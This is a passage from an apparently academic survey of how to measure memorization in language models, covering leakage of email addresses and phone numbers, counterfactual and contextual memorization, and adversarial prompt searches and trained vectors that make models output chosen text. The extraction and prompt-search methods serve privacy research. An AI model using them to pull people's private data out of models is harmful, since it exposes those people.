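Luo and colleagues conclude that earlier evaluations substantially overestimated the leakage of personal data. To test this on a model that others had used, they ran GPT-J on the Enron emails. Given the prefixes, it completed 333 addresses, a rate of 0.95%. The average overlap was 0.77 for the addresses it completed correctly and 0.55 for those it missed. Given names, it recovered 28 addresses, half of them at public email services such as Hotmail.

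Nakka, Frikha and colleagues (2024) obtained a far higher rate from the same model and email collection in *PII-Scope*. They noticed that the 3,333 people in a widely used Enron test set shared only 404 email domains, so an attacker who showed the model a few example addresses would often reveal the target's domain too. They kept one person per domain and tested 308 people. True prefixes of 150 tokens still recovered 21.5% of the addresses in a single attempt, and 256 sampled attempts with prefixes of various lengths recovered 39.0%.

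Keeping one person per domain prevents one person's address from revealing another's, but it doesn't remove clues in the true prefix. One of the example prefixes in *PII-Scope* is a signature with the person's name and employer, so some of the 21.5% may be guesses. The test set also probably contains more of the frequently repeated addresses than the other sample, because it derives from the one by Huang and colleagues, who had dropped domains that appeared fewer than three times. Calculating the overlap for these 308 prompts and running the same test on matched unseen addresses would show how much of the difference is due to memory.

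Subramani and colleagues also found much higher rates than Luo and colleagues. They checked 483 pieces of personal information from the Pile by hand and prompted Pythia models with up to 80 tokens of true prefix. Pythia 6.9B completed 19.6% of the email addresses, 14.2% of the IP addresses (the numbers that identify devices on the internet) and between 3% and 5% of the phone numbers. The IP address result is the hardest to reconcile with the view that models mostly guess, because nobody can work out an IP address from a person's name. But a server log may repeat the same IP address on every line, so the model may only have to copy it from the prompt. Subramani and colleagues did not control for overlap between the prompt and the answer, so their figures can't settle the matter either.

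The low rates may not hold for larger models. In the study by Subramani and colleagues, the share of items completed rose from 2.7% for a model with 160 million weights to 13.6% for one with 6.9 billion. The largest model that Luo and colleagues tested has 13 billion weights, which is small by the standards of 2026, and those weights are shared among 61 languages. Llama 3.1 70B, which is no longer new, can reproduce nearly all of a novel. The low rates for mGPT are therefore weak evidence about the phone numbers and addresses that current models have stored.

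Reports about current chatbots don't fill the gap, because many chatbots can now search the web before they answer. The pages they find become part of the prompt, and a phone number on one of those pages has an overlap of 1. Gizmodo (2026) described how ChatGPT gave out a reporter's real but outdated address and phone number, and noted the common assumption that such details come from training data.

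## Text a model could complete without having seen it

Cue overlap measures how much of an answer the prompt supplies. But a model can also complete a target it has never seen, using words and facts it learned from other texts. To control for this, researchers can train a second model on the same data without the target, much as a memory experiment can test people who never studied the list. If the second model completes the target just as well, the first model's success can be explained without assuming that it stored that target.

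### Training with and without a document

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, turned this comparison into a measure. Let D be a collection of documents, x one of them, S a random part of D, A(S) the model that results from training on S, and M a score for how well a model predicts x. The counterfactual memorization of x is:

mem(x) = average M(A(S), x) when S contains x − average M(A(S), x) when S does not contain x

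The score M is the share of a document's tokens that the model ranks first, given the correct preceding text. If models trained on a news article get 60% of its tokens right on average and models trained without it get 35%, the article's memorization score is the difference, 0.25. The calculation for the boathouse sentence made the same comparison in bits, but used one model trained with the sentence and one trained without it instead of averaging over several.

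Averaging across models evens out chance differences between training runs, which are usually larger than the effect of one document. Zhang and colleagues reused the same models for all documents to avoid training many pairs for each one. For each of three collections, they trained 400 models, each on a random quarter of about 2.1 million documents, so each document was in the training data of about 100 models and missing from that of about 300.

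This takes much less computation than separate pairs, but training 400 models on a quarter of the data each still takes about 100 times as much computation as training one model on all of it. These models had about 112 million weights each. Llama 3.1 70B has more than 600 times as many, so training a hundred models of that size to audit one is impractical.

Unusual text scored highest. An article printed entirely in capital letters scored 0.65 and a recipe 0.58. A news story about a suspended Texas student scored 0.28, and two automatically generated reports on stock options scored about 0.04. Some very difficult documents also scored low, because the models failed to learn them even when they were in the training data.

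A document can get a low score overall even if the model has stored a detail from it. Suppose Dana's ferry booking reference takes up eight tokens of a 400-token email that otherwise consists of standard phrases. Storing the reference perfectly would give the model at most eight more correct tokens, which would add no more than 0.02 to the email's score. A privacy test should score the reference alone, where storing it would raise the number of correct tokens from almost none to all eight.

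### Completing passages after their removal

Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, applied the idea to exact completion. They trained models with up to 2.8 billion weights on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. They then prompted the models with the first 25 tokens of every training document and checked whether greedy decoding produced the next 25. The model with 1.6 billion weights did so for 151,598 documents.

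Researchers deleted from the training data the passages that a model had completed, then trained new models from scratch. When they deleted only exact copies of the 50-token passages, the new models still completed up to 40% of them. When they deleted all text that shared five or more consecutive tokens with any of the passages, the figure fell to about 1%.

Most of the surviving completions were fairly easy to explain. Many came from pages that a website generates from a template, such as surname histories in which only the surname changes. Others were standard definitions, including one of dyslexia. Liu and colleagues searched the original data for passages within 20 edits of some randomly chosen survivors and found near-duplicates of every one. The completions that survived the five-token filter were more often simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. The researchers found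 no case in which a model had creatively composed an unseen passage.

The drop from 40% to 1% may not be due only to removing near-duplicates, because the five-token filter deleted about 31% of all the training data. That included a lot of ordinary text, so the new model may also have been worse at predicting from general knowledge. A filter that deleted passages with ten shared tokens removed only about 1.6% of the data. The model trained with that filter had a success rate between the other two, which is a fairer measure of what near-duplicates contribute.

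The 40% also applies to an unusual kind of text, because it is a share of the openings that the first model had already completed, and web pages often open with standard headings. The targets are only 25 tokens long, short enough for accidental matches. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the exact-removal design with OLMo-2-1B and found that the openings the model completed were especially likely to be licences or other boilerplate. Llama 3.1 70B's failure on unseen novels showed that long passages of fiction are much harder to complete without having seen them.

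### What counts as leaving a text out

A model "trained without the text" may still have trained on near-duplicates of it if only exact copies were deleted. In a collection of about two million news articles, Zhang and colleagues found that about 38,000 had at least one near-duplicate. Among these, articles with more near-duplicates tended to have lower counterfactual scores (a correlation of −0.39).

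If an article has ten near-copies in the collection, a model trained on a random quarter of the documents misses all ten with probability 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%. So about 94% of the models trained without the article have still trained on at least one near-copy. They predict the article nearly as well as the models trained on it, so the score is close to zero.

A score near zero shows that this one document made almost no difference. But to find out whether the model has stored Marta Lindqvist's phone number, a tester has to leave every email that contains it out of the training data, including copies with different spacing or punctuation. For a novel, the tester would also have to find quotations from it on other websites, which is probably why so few people have tried.

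Even a thorough search for shared phrases may miss training data that lets a model complete a text. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues took recent texts of about 1,000 characters, including part of a news article on the sprinter Noah Lyles, and produced up to 2,000 altered versions of each. One method replaced about half the tokens with random ones, in different places each time. After further training on these versions, a model with only 500 million weights could complete an original exactly.

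No altered version contained a long stretch of the original, so a search for long matches would classify the original as unseen, even though the information plainly came from it. Liu and colleagues built these data on purpose and found nothing so extreme in ordinary web pages, but misspelled transcripts and partial quotations work in a similar way. Completing text that is "not in the training data" therefore shows general knowledge only if the tester has also ruled out altered copies.

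### The best a model could do without the text

Even when every copy of a document is removed from one model's training data, the comparison with a model that saw it depends on how long the two have trained. Long training on a fixed set of documents eventually makes a model worse at predicting documents outside that set. Zhang and colleagues trained for 60 passes through the data, although accuracy on unseen documents began to fall after about five. Some of the gap they measured may therefore come from the models trained without the document getting worse at predicting it, rather than from the other models storing it.

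Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, propose a stricter measure, *contextual memorization*. They introduce it with the example of two people who learn a German paragraph by heart, one who speaks German and one who speaks only English. The German speaker could have predicted many of the words anyway, so the English speaker had to memorize more. To measure how much of a text a model has memorized, a tester therefore first needs to know how well the model could have predicted that text after learning the language from the rest of its training data.

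They use the model's *loss* on the text, which is low when the model gives the text a high probability and can be expressed in bits. The threshold is the lowest loss that a model trained without the text reaches at any point in its training. A text counts as contextually memorized once the loss of the model trained with it falls below that threshold. The score is:

score = (lowest loss without the text − current loss with the text) / lowest loss without the text

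In their version of counterfactual memorization, the loss without the text comes from the same moment in training instead. These invented figures show the difference for a single target:

| Passes through the data | Bits, text in training data | Bits, text left out | Counterfactual score | Contextual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 27 | 30 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 5 | 18 | 25 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
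| 10 | 6 | 32 | 0.81 | 0.76 |

The model trained without the text reaches its best result, 25 bits, after five passes. After three passes, the model trained on the text is ahead of the other model, but its 27 bits is still worse than the 25 that general learning can achieve by itself, so the contextual score is zero. After ten passes, the gap between the two models is 26 bits. The contextual measure leaves out seven of those bits because they come only from the model without the text getting worse, from 25 bits to 32.

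The contextual measure is always at least as strict as the counterfactual one, because the lowest loss in a training run cannot be higher than the loss at any particular point in it. Contextual memorization therefore starts no earlier than counterfactual memorization, and its score is no higher.

Ghosh and colleagues tested the measures mainly on artificial languages, where a grammar determines how probable each string is. They also tried a fixed threshold, which counts a string as memorized when its loss falls below 0.2. An ordinary completion test similarly applies one standard to every text. For each language, they looked at the point where the model predicted new strings best. The threshold flagged nearly all the strings of a very predictable language and none of the strings of an unpredictable one. The contextual measure, however, counted nearly all the strings of the unpredictable language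 as memorized at that point. A fixed threshold can thus wrongly show that one kind of text is more memorized than another, because it doesn't account for how easy each was to predict without memorization.

This method again takes a lot of computation, because the tester has to retrain the model for every text and track its loss throughout. For the artificial languages, Ghosh and colleagues avoided this by using the loss on unseen strings that were equally frequent. This worked well, but it would be harder with ordinary writing, where two sentences that each occur once may differ greatly in how predictable they are. A booking reference, for example, is much harder to predict than a polite closing line.

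### Borrowing a model trained on other data

Using an existing model with different training data as the control, as Carlini and colleagues did with GPT-2, avoids training a new one. Ghosh and colleagues took 10,000 strings that Pythia 1B completes and tested OLMo-1B, which was trained on a separate collection, on them. OLMo got at least 90% of the tokens right for 52% of the strings, and did as well as Pythia or better on 39%. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that these strings are predictable from context and not specifically memorized.

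Some of their examples support this, such as a list of consecutive dates. But another, a line of web code, contains a cryptographic fingerprint, a long string of random-looking characters that browsers use to check a downloaded file. Both models complete the line perfectly. Nobody can predict those characters from the text before them, so both models must have stored them, presumably because the line appears on many web pages. Their list also includes a passage from the Book of Acts and a standard software licence.

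The borrowed model therefore filters out both text that is easy to work out and text that is widely copied. This may matter little for privacy, because a string found in two separate collections is less likely to be a secret. But the 39% is misleading as an estimate of how much of Pythia's output comes from storage.

### Comparing the true prefix with random ones

*A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh, 2026) describes a test that doesn't need a second model. Suppose a training document contains "The murder was committed by John Doe". A model may complete the sentence correctly because it has stored it, or because "John Doe" is a common placeholder that it produces in many contexts. To tell these apart, the test checks whether the model also produces the name after unrelated prompts.

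Let p be the true prefix and s the target. P(s|p) is the probability of the target after its true prefix, and P(s) is its average probability after prefixes drawn at random from the training data. Bayes' rule relates them:

P(s|p) = P(p|s) × P(s) / P(p)

P(s|p) can therefore be high simply because P(s) is high, which is the case of a target that turns up everywhere. It can also be high because P(p|s) is much larger than P(p), which means that the target points strongly to this prefix. Dividing both sides by P(s) isolates the second possibility:

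P(s|p) / P(s) = P(p|s) / P(p)

A text is *prior-aware memorized* if P(s|p) is above a threshold m and this ratio is above a threshold n. The first condition ensures that the model has a realistic chance of producing the target. Tiwari and colleagues set m at 1% for targets of four tokens and 0.01% for targets of fifty.

Two invented cases show what the ratio adds:

| | Target common everywhere | Target rare elsewhere |
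|---|---|---|
| P(s\|p) | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| P(s) | 0.20 | 0.0002 |
| Ratio | 3 | 3,000 |
| Bits saved by the true prefix | 1.6 | 11.6 |

A test based only on P(s|p) gives the same result for both targets, because the model produces each in 60% of attempts. But the model also produces the first target 20% of the time when given a random prompt, so the true prefix only triples that target's probability. The true prefix makes the second target 3,000 times more probable. If n were 100, only the second target would count as memorized.

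Nobody can calculate P(s) exactly, because that would mean running the model on every possible prefix. Tiwari and colleagues instead draw c prefixes q₁, q₂, … at random from the training data and take the average:

estimate of P(s) = [P(s|q₁) + P(s|q₂) + … + P(s|q_c)] / c

They use 5,000 prefixes and repeat the procedure five times. The estimate is right on average, and they prove that its variance is at most 1/(4c), where c is the number of prefixes. With 5,000 prefixes, the standard deviation could be as high as 0.007. That hardly matters when P(s) is 0.20, but it is 35 times a P(s) of 0.0002. The true error is usually smaller than this limit, but it can still be serious. If P(s) is 0.0002 because one prefix in 5,000 makes the target certain and the rest make it practically impossible, a sample of 5,000 has a 37% chance of containing no such prefix. The estimate would then be almost zero,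 which would make the ratio enormous.

### How well the ratio tracks retraining

Tiwari and colleagues compared the ratio with counterfactual memorization on 50 pairs of prefix and target from Wikipedia articles. The targets were names ranging from "Starlicide", which occurred once, to "United States of America", which occurred about 500 times. For each pair, they removed that combination of prefix and target, left other occurrences of the name in place, and retrained a small GPT-2 model. The logarithm of the ratio correlated with the counterfactual score at 0.71.

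This is encouraging but weaker than it sounds, because the two scores have a term in common:

counterfactual score = log P(s|p) in the original model − log P(s|p) in the retrained model

prior-aware score = log P(s|p) in the original model − log P(s)

Any two scores built this way will tend to rise and fall together. If the three different terms were unrelated and varied equally, the correlation would still be 0.5. With 50 pairs, a measured correlation of 0.71 is compatible with a true value between about 0.54 and 0.83. A more informative check would compare log P(s) with the retrained model's log P(s|p), since the ratio is meant to use the first as a substitute for the second.

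Tiwari and colleagues also ran an experiment with artificial near-duplicates, and both scores rose as exact copies of a target replaced altered ones. Together, the results suggest that the ratio can roughly rank texts. The researchers recommend it for that purpose, but not as a calibrated substitute for retraining.

### What failing the test means

Tiwari and colleagues then applied the test to Meta's OPT and Llama model families. In the largest models, between 55% and 90% of the sequences that would count as memorized under an ordinary test failed the new one. The share was highest for four-token names, many of them belonging to politicians, celebrities and countries. Tiwari and colleagues conclude that a model could produce these sequences without having trained on them.

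Even if that is true of the sequences, the model may still have stored the names in them. One of the targets with a low ratio is Leon Jaworski, the name of a special prosecutor in the Watergate case. A model could not work out that name from grammar alone. It learned the name from the training data and holds it in its weights, although it could probably have learned it without this particular document. At best, then, the ratio separates item-specific storage from general knowledge, which the model also stores.

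The ratio does not always make the first distinction either, because a high value shows only that the target depends on the prompt. Marta's plain work address would almost never appear after a random prefix, so its ratio would be very high, even though a model can assemble the address from the prompt. The same is true when a prompt counts from 1 to 20 and the target continues from 21. A random prefix is the right control for a target that is common everywhere, but a tester still needs matched unseen targets to measure how much the true prefix reveals about the target.

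Tiwari and colleagues also tested 1,000 sequences from a public data-extraction challenge, each made up of a 50-token prefix and a 50-token target. About 40% of those that would count as memorized under an ordinary test failed the new one, although each sequence occurs only once in the Pile. That count is for the prefix and target together, so the target alone could be common. The same licence paragraph could follow hundreds of different file headings, for example, and each combination would still be unique. The count also excludes near-duplicates. The result shows that a single exact occurrence doesn't make a text rare, but it isn't evidence that models compose unique 50-token passages from general knowledge.

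### Where to set the threshold

All these percentages depend on n. Tiwari and colleagues set it separately for each model, as the average ratio for texts they consider easy to predict. They list seven short phrases, such as "Thank you for your time and consideration", and five longer passages in the style of business emails and software guides. Setting n this way accounts for some ordinary prediction from the prompt, because "Thank you for your" also makes the rest of the phrase much more likely.

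A single outlier can distort an average over so few texts, however. If six of the phrases had a ratio of 50 and the seventh had a ratio of 5,000, the threshold would be 757. Tiwari and colleagues varied the threshold, n, and found that the number of memorized four-token names stayed stable until they had lowered it by more than half. For 50-token targets, the number stayed between 4 and 29 in the OPT models, even with the threshold at zero. At zero, the second condition no longer excludes anything, so an ordinary test would have flagged no more than 29 of the roughly 5,000 passages. Percentages for long passages in these models are therefore based on very few cases.

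Some of the published ratios are also hard to reconcile with the formula, because they imply implausibly high probabilities under random prompts. The ratio for Leon Jaworski is 3.0. Since P(s|p) had to be above 1%, P(s) would be at least 0.33%, and the model would write his name after about one random prefix in 300. A 50-token passage of dialogue between a woman called Emma and a ship's purser has a ratio of 1.48, which implies that random prompts produce those exact words about two-thirds as often as the true prefix does. The published numbers may be averages per token, in which case the true prefix would make the dialogue more than 300 million times as probable as random prompts do (1.48⁵⁰). Calling the passage common would then be strange, and the shares that fail the test would need a different interpretation.

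The tester could choose n better by calculating the ratio for passages written after the model's training, of the same kind and length as the targets, and setting the threshold so that, say, only 1% of these new passages pass. Tiwari and colleagues acknowledge that their threshold does not guarantee any particular rate of false alarms, but this one would, at least for texts that resemble the new passages. It would also be stricter on targets that are easy to predict from their prefixes, because the new passages have informative prefixes too.

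## Prompts found by search, and how much information they carry

A tester who knows the target text can search for a prompt that makes the model produce it. This can uncover stored text that the true prefix does not elicit. But because the target guides the search, the prompt it finds may contain the target, sometimes in a form that nobody can read.

### When any prompt counts

If a tester types "Repeat the following" and then a sentence, a capable model will return the sentence whether or not it trained on it. Under a definition that accepts any prompt, every text therefore counts as memorized, even text the model never trained on. Cooper and colleagues asked a chat version of OLMo 2 32B to copy 50-token passages from Wikipedia. It exactly copied 70.1% of 3,000 passages from its training data and 70.6% of 3,000 newer passages.

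The 2021 paper that first defined extraction for language models notes in a footnote that a prompt can simply ask the model to repeat a text. According to the paper, banning such requests would not help, since a user could ask for the same text in lower case instead, so its tests used only short prompts. But a short prompt can also produce a long text that the model never stored. Morris and colleagues give the example of "repeat cat 1000 times".

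Two later proposals try to exclude trivial prompts without banning any particular wording. One requires the prompt to be shorter than the target, and the other requires that several different prompts produce the target.

### The adversarial compression ratio

Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, compare the length of the target with that of the shortest prompt that elicits it. Let y be the target and x* the shortest prompt from which the model produces y with greedy decoding. Then:

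adversarial compression ratio = tokens in y / tokens in x*

"Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression" divides the number of tokens in a training text by the number in the shortest prompt that makes the model output it, and counts the text as memorized if the ratio is above 1. A request to repeat the text doesn't meet this threshold, because the prompt contains the whole text plus a few more words. The four-token prompt "urgesTOBE quote!" does, because it produces the 12-token line "To be or not to be, that is the question.", for a ratio of 3.

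There are too many possible prompts to try them all, so the test uses a search method called greedy coordinate gradient. It starts from random tokens and calculates which replacements are likely to make the target more probable. It then tries a batch of these replacements, keeps the best and repeats. The first search uses five tokens. If it finds a working prompt, the next search uses one token fewer, and if it fails, the next uses five more. The search may miss a shorter prompt, so the measured ratio of target length to prompt length can be too low but not too high.

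For Pythia 1.4B, the average ratio on 100 famous quotations was 1.17, and 47% of the quotations counted as memorized. For versions that ChatGPT had paraphrased, the average was 0.68, and 11% counted as memorized. The search found no prompt shorter than the target for any of 100 random token strings, or for any of the sentences from Associated Press articles published after the model's training.

### Counting bits instead of tokens

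A short prompt can carry a lot of information. In a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a freely chosen token carries up to log₂ 32,000 bits, or about 15. Suppose a search finds a six-token prompt that makes a model produce a 24-token target. The prompt can carry about 90 bits. If the target is ordinary prose that the model can encode at 2.5 bits per token, specifying it takes only 60 bits, even if it wasn't in the training data. The prompt could therefore supply all the information needed, so the 4-to-1 ratio of target length to prompt length is not strong evidence of memorization.

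There are about 2⁹⁰ six-token prompts. If each produced an independent draw from the model's general predictions, with a 2⁻⁶⁰ chance of matching the target, about 2³⁰ of them, or a billion, would produce it. The prompt would then work like an entry number in a catalogue of plausible sentences, and the search would only have to find a number whose entry is the target.

Real models are much harder to steer than this. Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, found that it took about eight chosen input tokens to control one arbitrary output token in a model with 70 million weights. This suggests that the search used only about an eighth of the prompt's capacity. If a search uses a share e of the capacity, V is the size of the vocabulary and h is the number of bits the model needs per token of an unseen text, then the text's ratio is roughly:

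ratio for unseen text = e × log₂ V / h

With 15 bits per prompt token, this gives:

| Share of the prompt's capacity used | Unseen text at 2.5 bits per token | Unseen text at 1.5 bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| One eighth | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| One quarter | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| All | 6 | 10 |

A threshold of 1 therefore works only while searches are inefficient and the text is hard to predict. Better search methods raise e, and better models lower h. Either could push unseen text over the threshold without any change in what the model has stored.

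Schwarzschild and colleagues discuss other thresholds. Under one, a text counts as memorized only if it compresses better with the model than with SMAZ, a simple program for compressing short strings. Far fewer of their texts meet this threshold. But SMAZ doesn't account for which sentences are plausible, so it is a poor guide to what a language model could predict. They also suggest using a language model that was certainly not trained on the target, which comes closer to measuring what a model could predict without having stored the text.

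Suppose such a model needs 300 bits to encode a target, and a six-token prompt makes the tested model produce it. With greedy decoding, the 2⁹⁰ possible six-token prompts can produce at most 2⁹⁰ different texts of the target's length. If each text has a probability of 2⁻³⁰⁰ or less, the chance that a new text would be among them is at most 2⁻²¹⁰. The tested model must therefore have stored information about the target.

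Some of the published successes nearly meet this stricter standard. Schwarzschild and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B Chat the request "Give me a famous quote" and searched for tokens to add. Adding two tokens, "Iron imper", made the model produce a 16-word quotation that begins with "Imperfection". The request is the same for every quotation, so only the two added tokens can identify this one, and they carry at most 30 bits. Although "imper" reveals the first word, 30 bits is very little information for the whole sentence, so the model had almost certainly stored it.

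Most successes are far less clear evidence of storage. At a ratio of 1.17, the average for famous quotations, the prompt can carry about 13 bits for every token of the target, several times what it takes to encode ordinary English. The model may well have stored the quotations, but the length of the prompt doesn't prove it.

### A quotation from after the training data

Cooper and colleagues tried the search on Llama 2 13B with two sports quotations. One, Wayne Gretzky's "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take", is widely quoted online. The other is a remark the basketball player Jalen Brunson made during the 2026 NBA Finals, years after the model was trained.

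| Quotation | Tokens in target | Tokens in prompt | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gretzky | 17 | 14 | 1.21 |
| Brunson | 23 | 22 | 1.05 |

Both targets passed. The prompt for Brunson's remark looks like gibberish, but it includes "allowed", "worst", "think" and "possible scenario", which all appear in the target. The Gretzky prompt shares no words with its target. Cooper and colleagues suggest adding a penalty to the prompt's length for each token it shares with the target. With a penalty of one, a single shared token would lower Brunson's ratio to 23/23, which no longer passes. The penalty would not catch a prompt that encodes the target without repeating its words.

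The result is weaker evidence against the original test than it seems, because Cooper and colleagues had to change what counts as a success. The published program checks each token of the target with the correct earlier tokens in place. In 11 of their 16 runs, prompts that passed this check failed to produce the target when the model generated text by itself, apparently because tiny numerical differences changed a token. They therefore required a geometric mean probability of at least 90% per token. For a 23-token target, that guarantees only about a 9% chance of producing the whole target in one sampled attempt.

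Even so, the Brunson case shows why the earlier controls were not enough. Random strings are the hardest targets because they need about 15 bits per token, so the search would fail on them even if it could supply enough information for an ordinary sentence. News sentences are a better control, but they differ from short, polished quotations. In addition, Schwarzschild and colleagues ran these controls only on Pythia models, while some of their main results are for Llama 2 and Phi-1.5.

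### Asking for several prompts

Dang and Mohaisen (2025), in *Memories Retrieved from Many Paths*, take a different approach. Citing Tulving's work on cued recall, they argue that many different prompts should be able to reach a text that a model has memorized well. The number of prompts they require depends on the target. For a target of n tokens, they give the model the first i tokens and record two things: pᵢ, the average probability of the remaining tokens (again a geometric mean), and mᵢ, the share of the remaining tokens that the model generates correctly. They do this for every i from 1 to n − 1:

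score = average of [(n − i) / i × pᵢ × mᵢ]

required prompts = score × n, rounded up

The factor (n − i) / i gives more weight to recall from a short beginning. Suppose a target has four tokens. Given one token, the model gets none of the rest right. Given two or three, it gets all the rest right, with an average probability of 0.9. The three products are 0, 0.9 and 0.3, so the score is 0.4. Multiplying by four gives 1.6, so the tester has to find two prompts.

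Dang and Mohaisen use the same search method as Schwarzschild and colleagues, but start each search from different random tokens and reject prompts that are too similar to each other. They allow ten searches per target, or twice the required number of prompts if that is more. The required number of prompts averaged 2.62 in a sample of 900 web passages.

The table shows their results for 95 famous quotations. The last two columns give the share of searches that found a working prompt.

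| Pythia model | Completed from true prefix | Memorized by the several-prompt test | Search success, memorized | Search success, other quotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | 67% | 20% | 60% | 1.8% |
| 410M | 76% | 40% | 75% | 3% |
| 1.4B | 73% | 71% | 87% | 6% |
| 6.9B | 55% | 84% | 90% | 10% |
| 12B | 46% | 83% | 75% | 4% |

A large gap between the last two columns is almost guaranteed, because Dang and Mohaisen call a quotation memorized only if the searches find enough prompts. They treat the gap as evidence that their test works, but to validate the test they would need an independent way to know which texts the model had stored, such as training one model with those texts and another without them.

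The fall in the true-prefix column is more interesting because Carlini and colleagues found that larger models complete more of their training data. The 12B model may have stored the quotations but continued some of them differently, for instance with a variant wording or a comment. Measuring the probability of each target would show whether the 12B model is less likely than the smaller models to produce it.

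The rise in the next column also has two possible explanations. Larger models may store more quotations, or they may be easier for the search to steer. None of 1,000 random strings passed at any model size, but random strings are too hard to produce for this result to rule out the second explanation. As a closer control, Dang and Mohaisen changed up to two words in each quotation, and only three of the 95 altered versions passed on Pythia 6.9B.

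That figure probably understates how often unseen text would pass. When they searched for prompts that would produce the altered quotations, the model often produced the originals instead, at least once for 94 of the 95. The stored original competed with the altered version, which would not happen with a new sentence that resembles nothing famous. These accidental recoveries are also some of the best evidence in the study that the originals are stored. The search was pushing the model towards different words, so the original words had to come from the weights, though the model may have produced some of them just because they were the more natural choice.

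### Would a common phrase pass?

Dang and Mohaisen acknowledge that a model might produce common phrases from several starting points, but their definition does little to exclude such phrases. A phrase such as "Thank you for your time and consideration" needs few bits, so a search should find many prompts for it, and finding two or five is not much harder than finding one. For a text that the model recalls poorly, the required number of prompts can drop to one, so any single prompt found by the search is enough. Their experiments did not include ordinary phrases or new but predictable sentences, which would be the most useful controls.

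Tiwari and colleagues' test excludes targets that the model also produces after unrelated prompts, so a stock phrase could fail it and pass Dang and Mohaisen's test on the same model. The several-prompt test is better understood as a measure of how easily prompts can elicit a text, which matters for leaks but does not show where the text came from.

Dang and Mohaisen also found that most of the prompts were barely related in meaning to the quotations. They conclude that the prompts work like keys that retrieve a stored entry. However, a prompt can carry information about a target without resembling it, just as a compressed file doesn't look like the original document. Prompts made of numbers instead of words are an extreme example.

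### Prompts made of trained vectors

A language model first converts each token of a prompt into a *vector*, a list of numbers. Someone with access to the weights can supply vectors directly instead of tokens, then adjust the numbers little by little, without changing the weights, until the model produces a chosen text.

Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, used this method to find out how much text one vector can hold. In Llama 3.1 8B, a vector has 4,096 numbers. At 16 bits each, it could carry 65,536 bits, compared with about 17 for a token from the model's vocabulary. To measure how much it did carry, they compared how many bits the model needed for the text with and without the vector in front:

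bits supplied = bits needed without the vector − bits needed with it

A separate vector was trained for each text, and a text counted as reproduced if the model predicted more than 99% of its tokens correctly when given the correct tokens before each one.

| Text | Longest length reproduced | Average bits supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Old books, probably in the training data | 1,568 tokens | 4,866 |
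| Fan fiction published after training | 1,568 tokens | 4,769 |
| Random words | 792 tokens | 4,541 |

The vector supplied roughly the same number of bits each time, about 7% of what it could carry. The model reproduced about twice as much prose as random text because it can predict part of any prose from general knowledge. It did no better on the old books than on the new fan fiction. Reproducing a text with a trained vector is therefore no evidence that the text was in the training data. The vector also takes up slightly more storage than the text it reproduces.

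The lengths would not reveal a modest advantage for the books, because the next length Kuratov and colleagues tried was 2,048 tokens. The passages were also ordinary ones from old books, and the model has probably memorized few of them. A passage it had stored almost completely would need very few bits from the vector, so a tester might still detect storage by measuring how much the vector has to supply.

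In *Exploring the Latent Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation*, Mezentsev and Oseledets (2025) got similar results when the model had to produce all the tokens at once. With two trained vectors, Llama 3.1 8B reproduced up to 724 tokens of old books, new fan fiction or text it had written, and up to 512 tokens of random words. *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that even one vector can make a model output 150 random characters.

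### Separating what a prompt could carry from what it does

Multiplying the number of tokens by 15 bits, or the number of vector entries by 16 bits, gives the most information a prompt could carry. If this limit is below what an unseen target needs, as with the two tokens added to "Give me a famous quote", the weights must have supplied the rest. If the limit is higher, the tester needs controls to find out how much the prompt supplied.

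Random text shows how much information a search can put into a prompt when the model can predict almost nothing. With unseen prose, the model's general knowledge also helps. With text from the training data, storage may help too, so the tester should compare training text with unseen prose of the same kind and length. The tester also has to use the same prompt length and the same amount of searching for every target. Otherwise a famous quotation may pass only because the search for it ran longer.

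Cooper and colleagues turn this comparison into a rule. The tester scores N unseen controls and then calculates:

p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as the target) / (N + 1)

If the target is unseen and comparable to the controls, the chance that p ≤ 0.01 is at most 1%. With 99 controls, the target has to beat all of them to reach that level. Gretzky's quotation beat the only control, Brunson's, which gives p = 1/2. One control was enough to show that unseen text can pass, but not that a ratio of 1.21 is unusually high. The rule also guards against false positives from requests to repeat a text, because the model copies the controls just as well.

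Another solution is to fix the prompt before testing the targets. Ozdayi, Peris and colleagues (2023), in *Controlling the Extraction of Memorized Data from Large Language Models via Prompt-Tuning*, trained one set of vectors on 14,000 passages from the Pile, then placed it in front of the true prefixes of 1,000 other passages. With 100 vectors, the share of passages that GPT-Neo 1.3B completed rose from 45.0% to 54.3%, and the share for a model with 125 million weights rose from 16.9% to 25.8%.

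These vectors could carry millions of bits, but they were trained without the 1,000 test passages, so most of the improvement probably comes from better retrieval of stored text. The vectors could still have supplied some answers if test passages had near-duplicates among the 14,000 training passages, or if the vectors made the model better at predicting this kind of text in general. Removing near-duplicates and testing the same vectors on passages the model never trained on would measure both effects.

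## Recognition tests: telling seen text from unseen text

Every test so far has asked a model to produce the target. A recognition test gives the model the complete target and measures the probability the model assigns to it. This can detect much weaker memorization, because training on a text may make it slightly more probable without enabling the model to produce any of it. But a model also assigns high probability to ordinary phrases it hasn't seen, so the tester has to compare the target with unseen text.

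### Choosing between two texts

The simplest test pairs a text from the training data with a *foil*, a comparable text that was not in the data. The tester runs the model on both and calculates the loss of each, here in bits per token:

loss(x) = −log₂ P(x) / number of tokens in x

A trial counts as correct if the seen text has the lower loss. A model with no memory of either text should be right half the time, as long as the seen texts are not inherently easier to predict.

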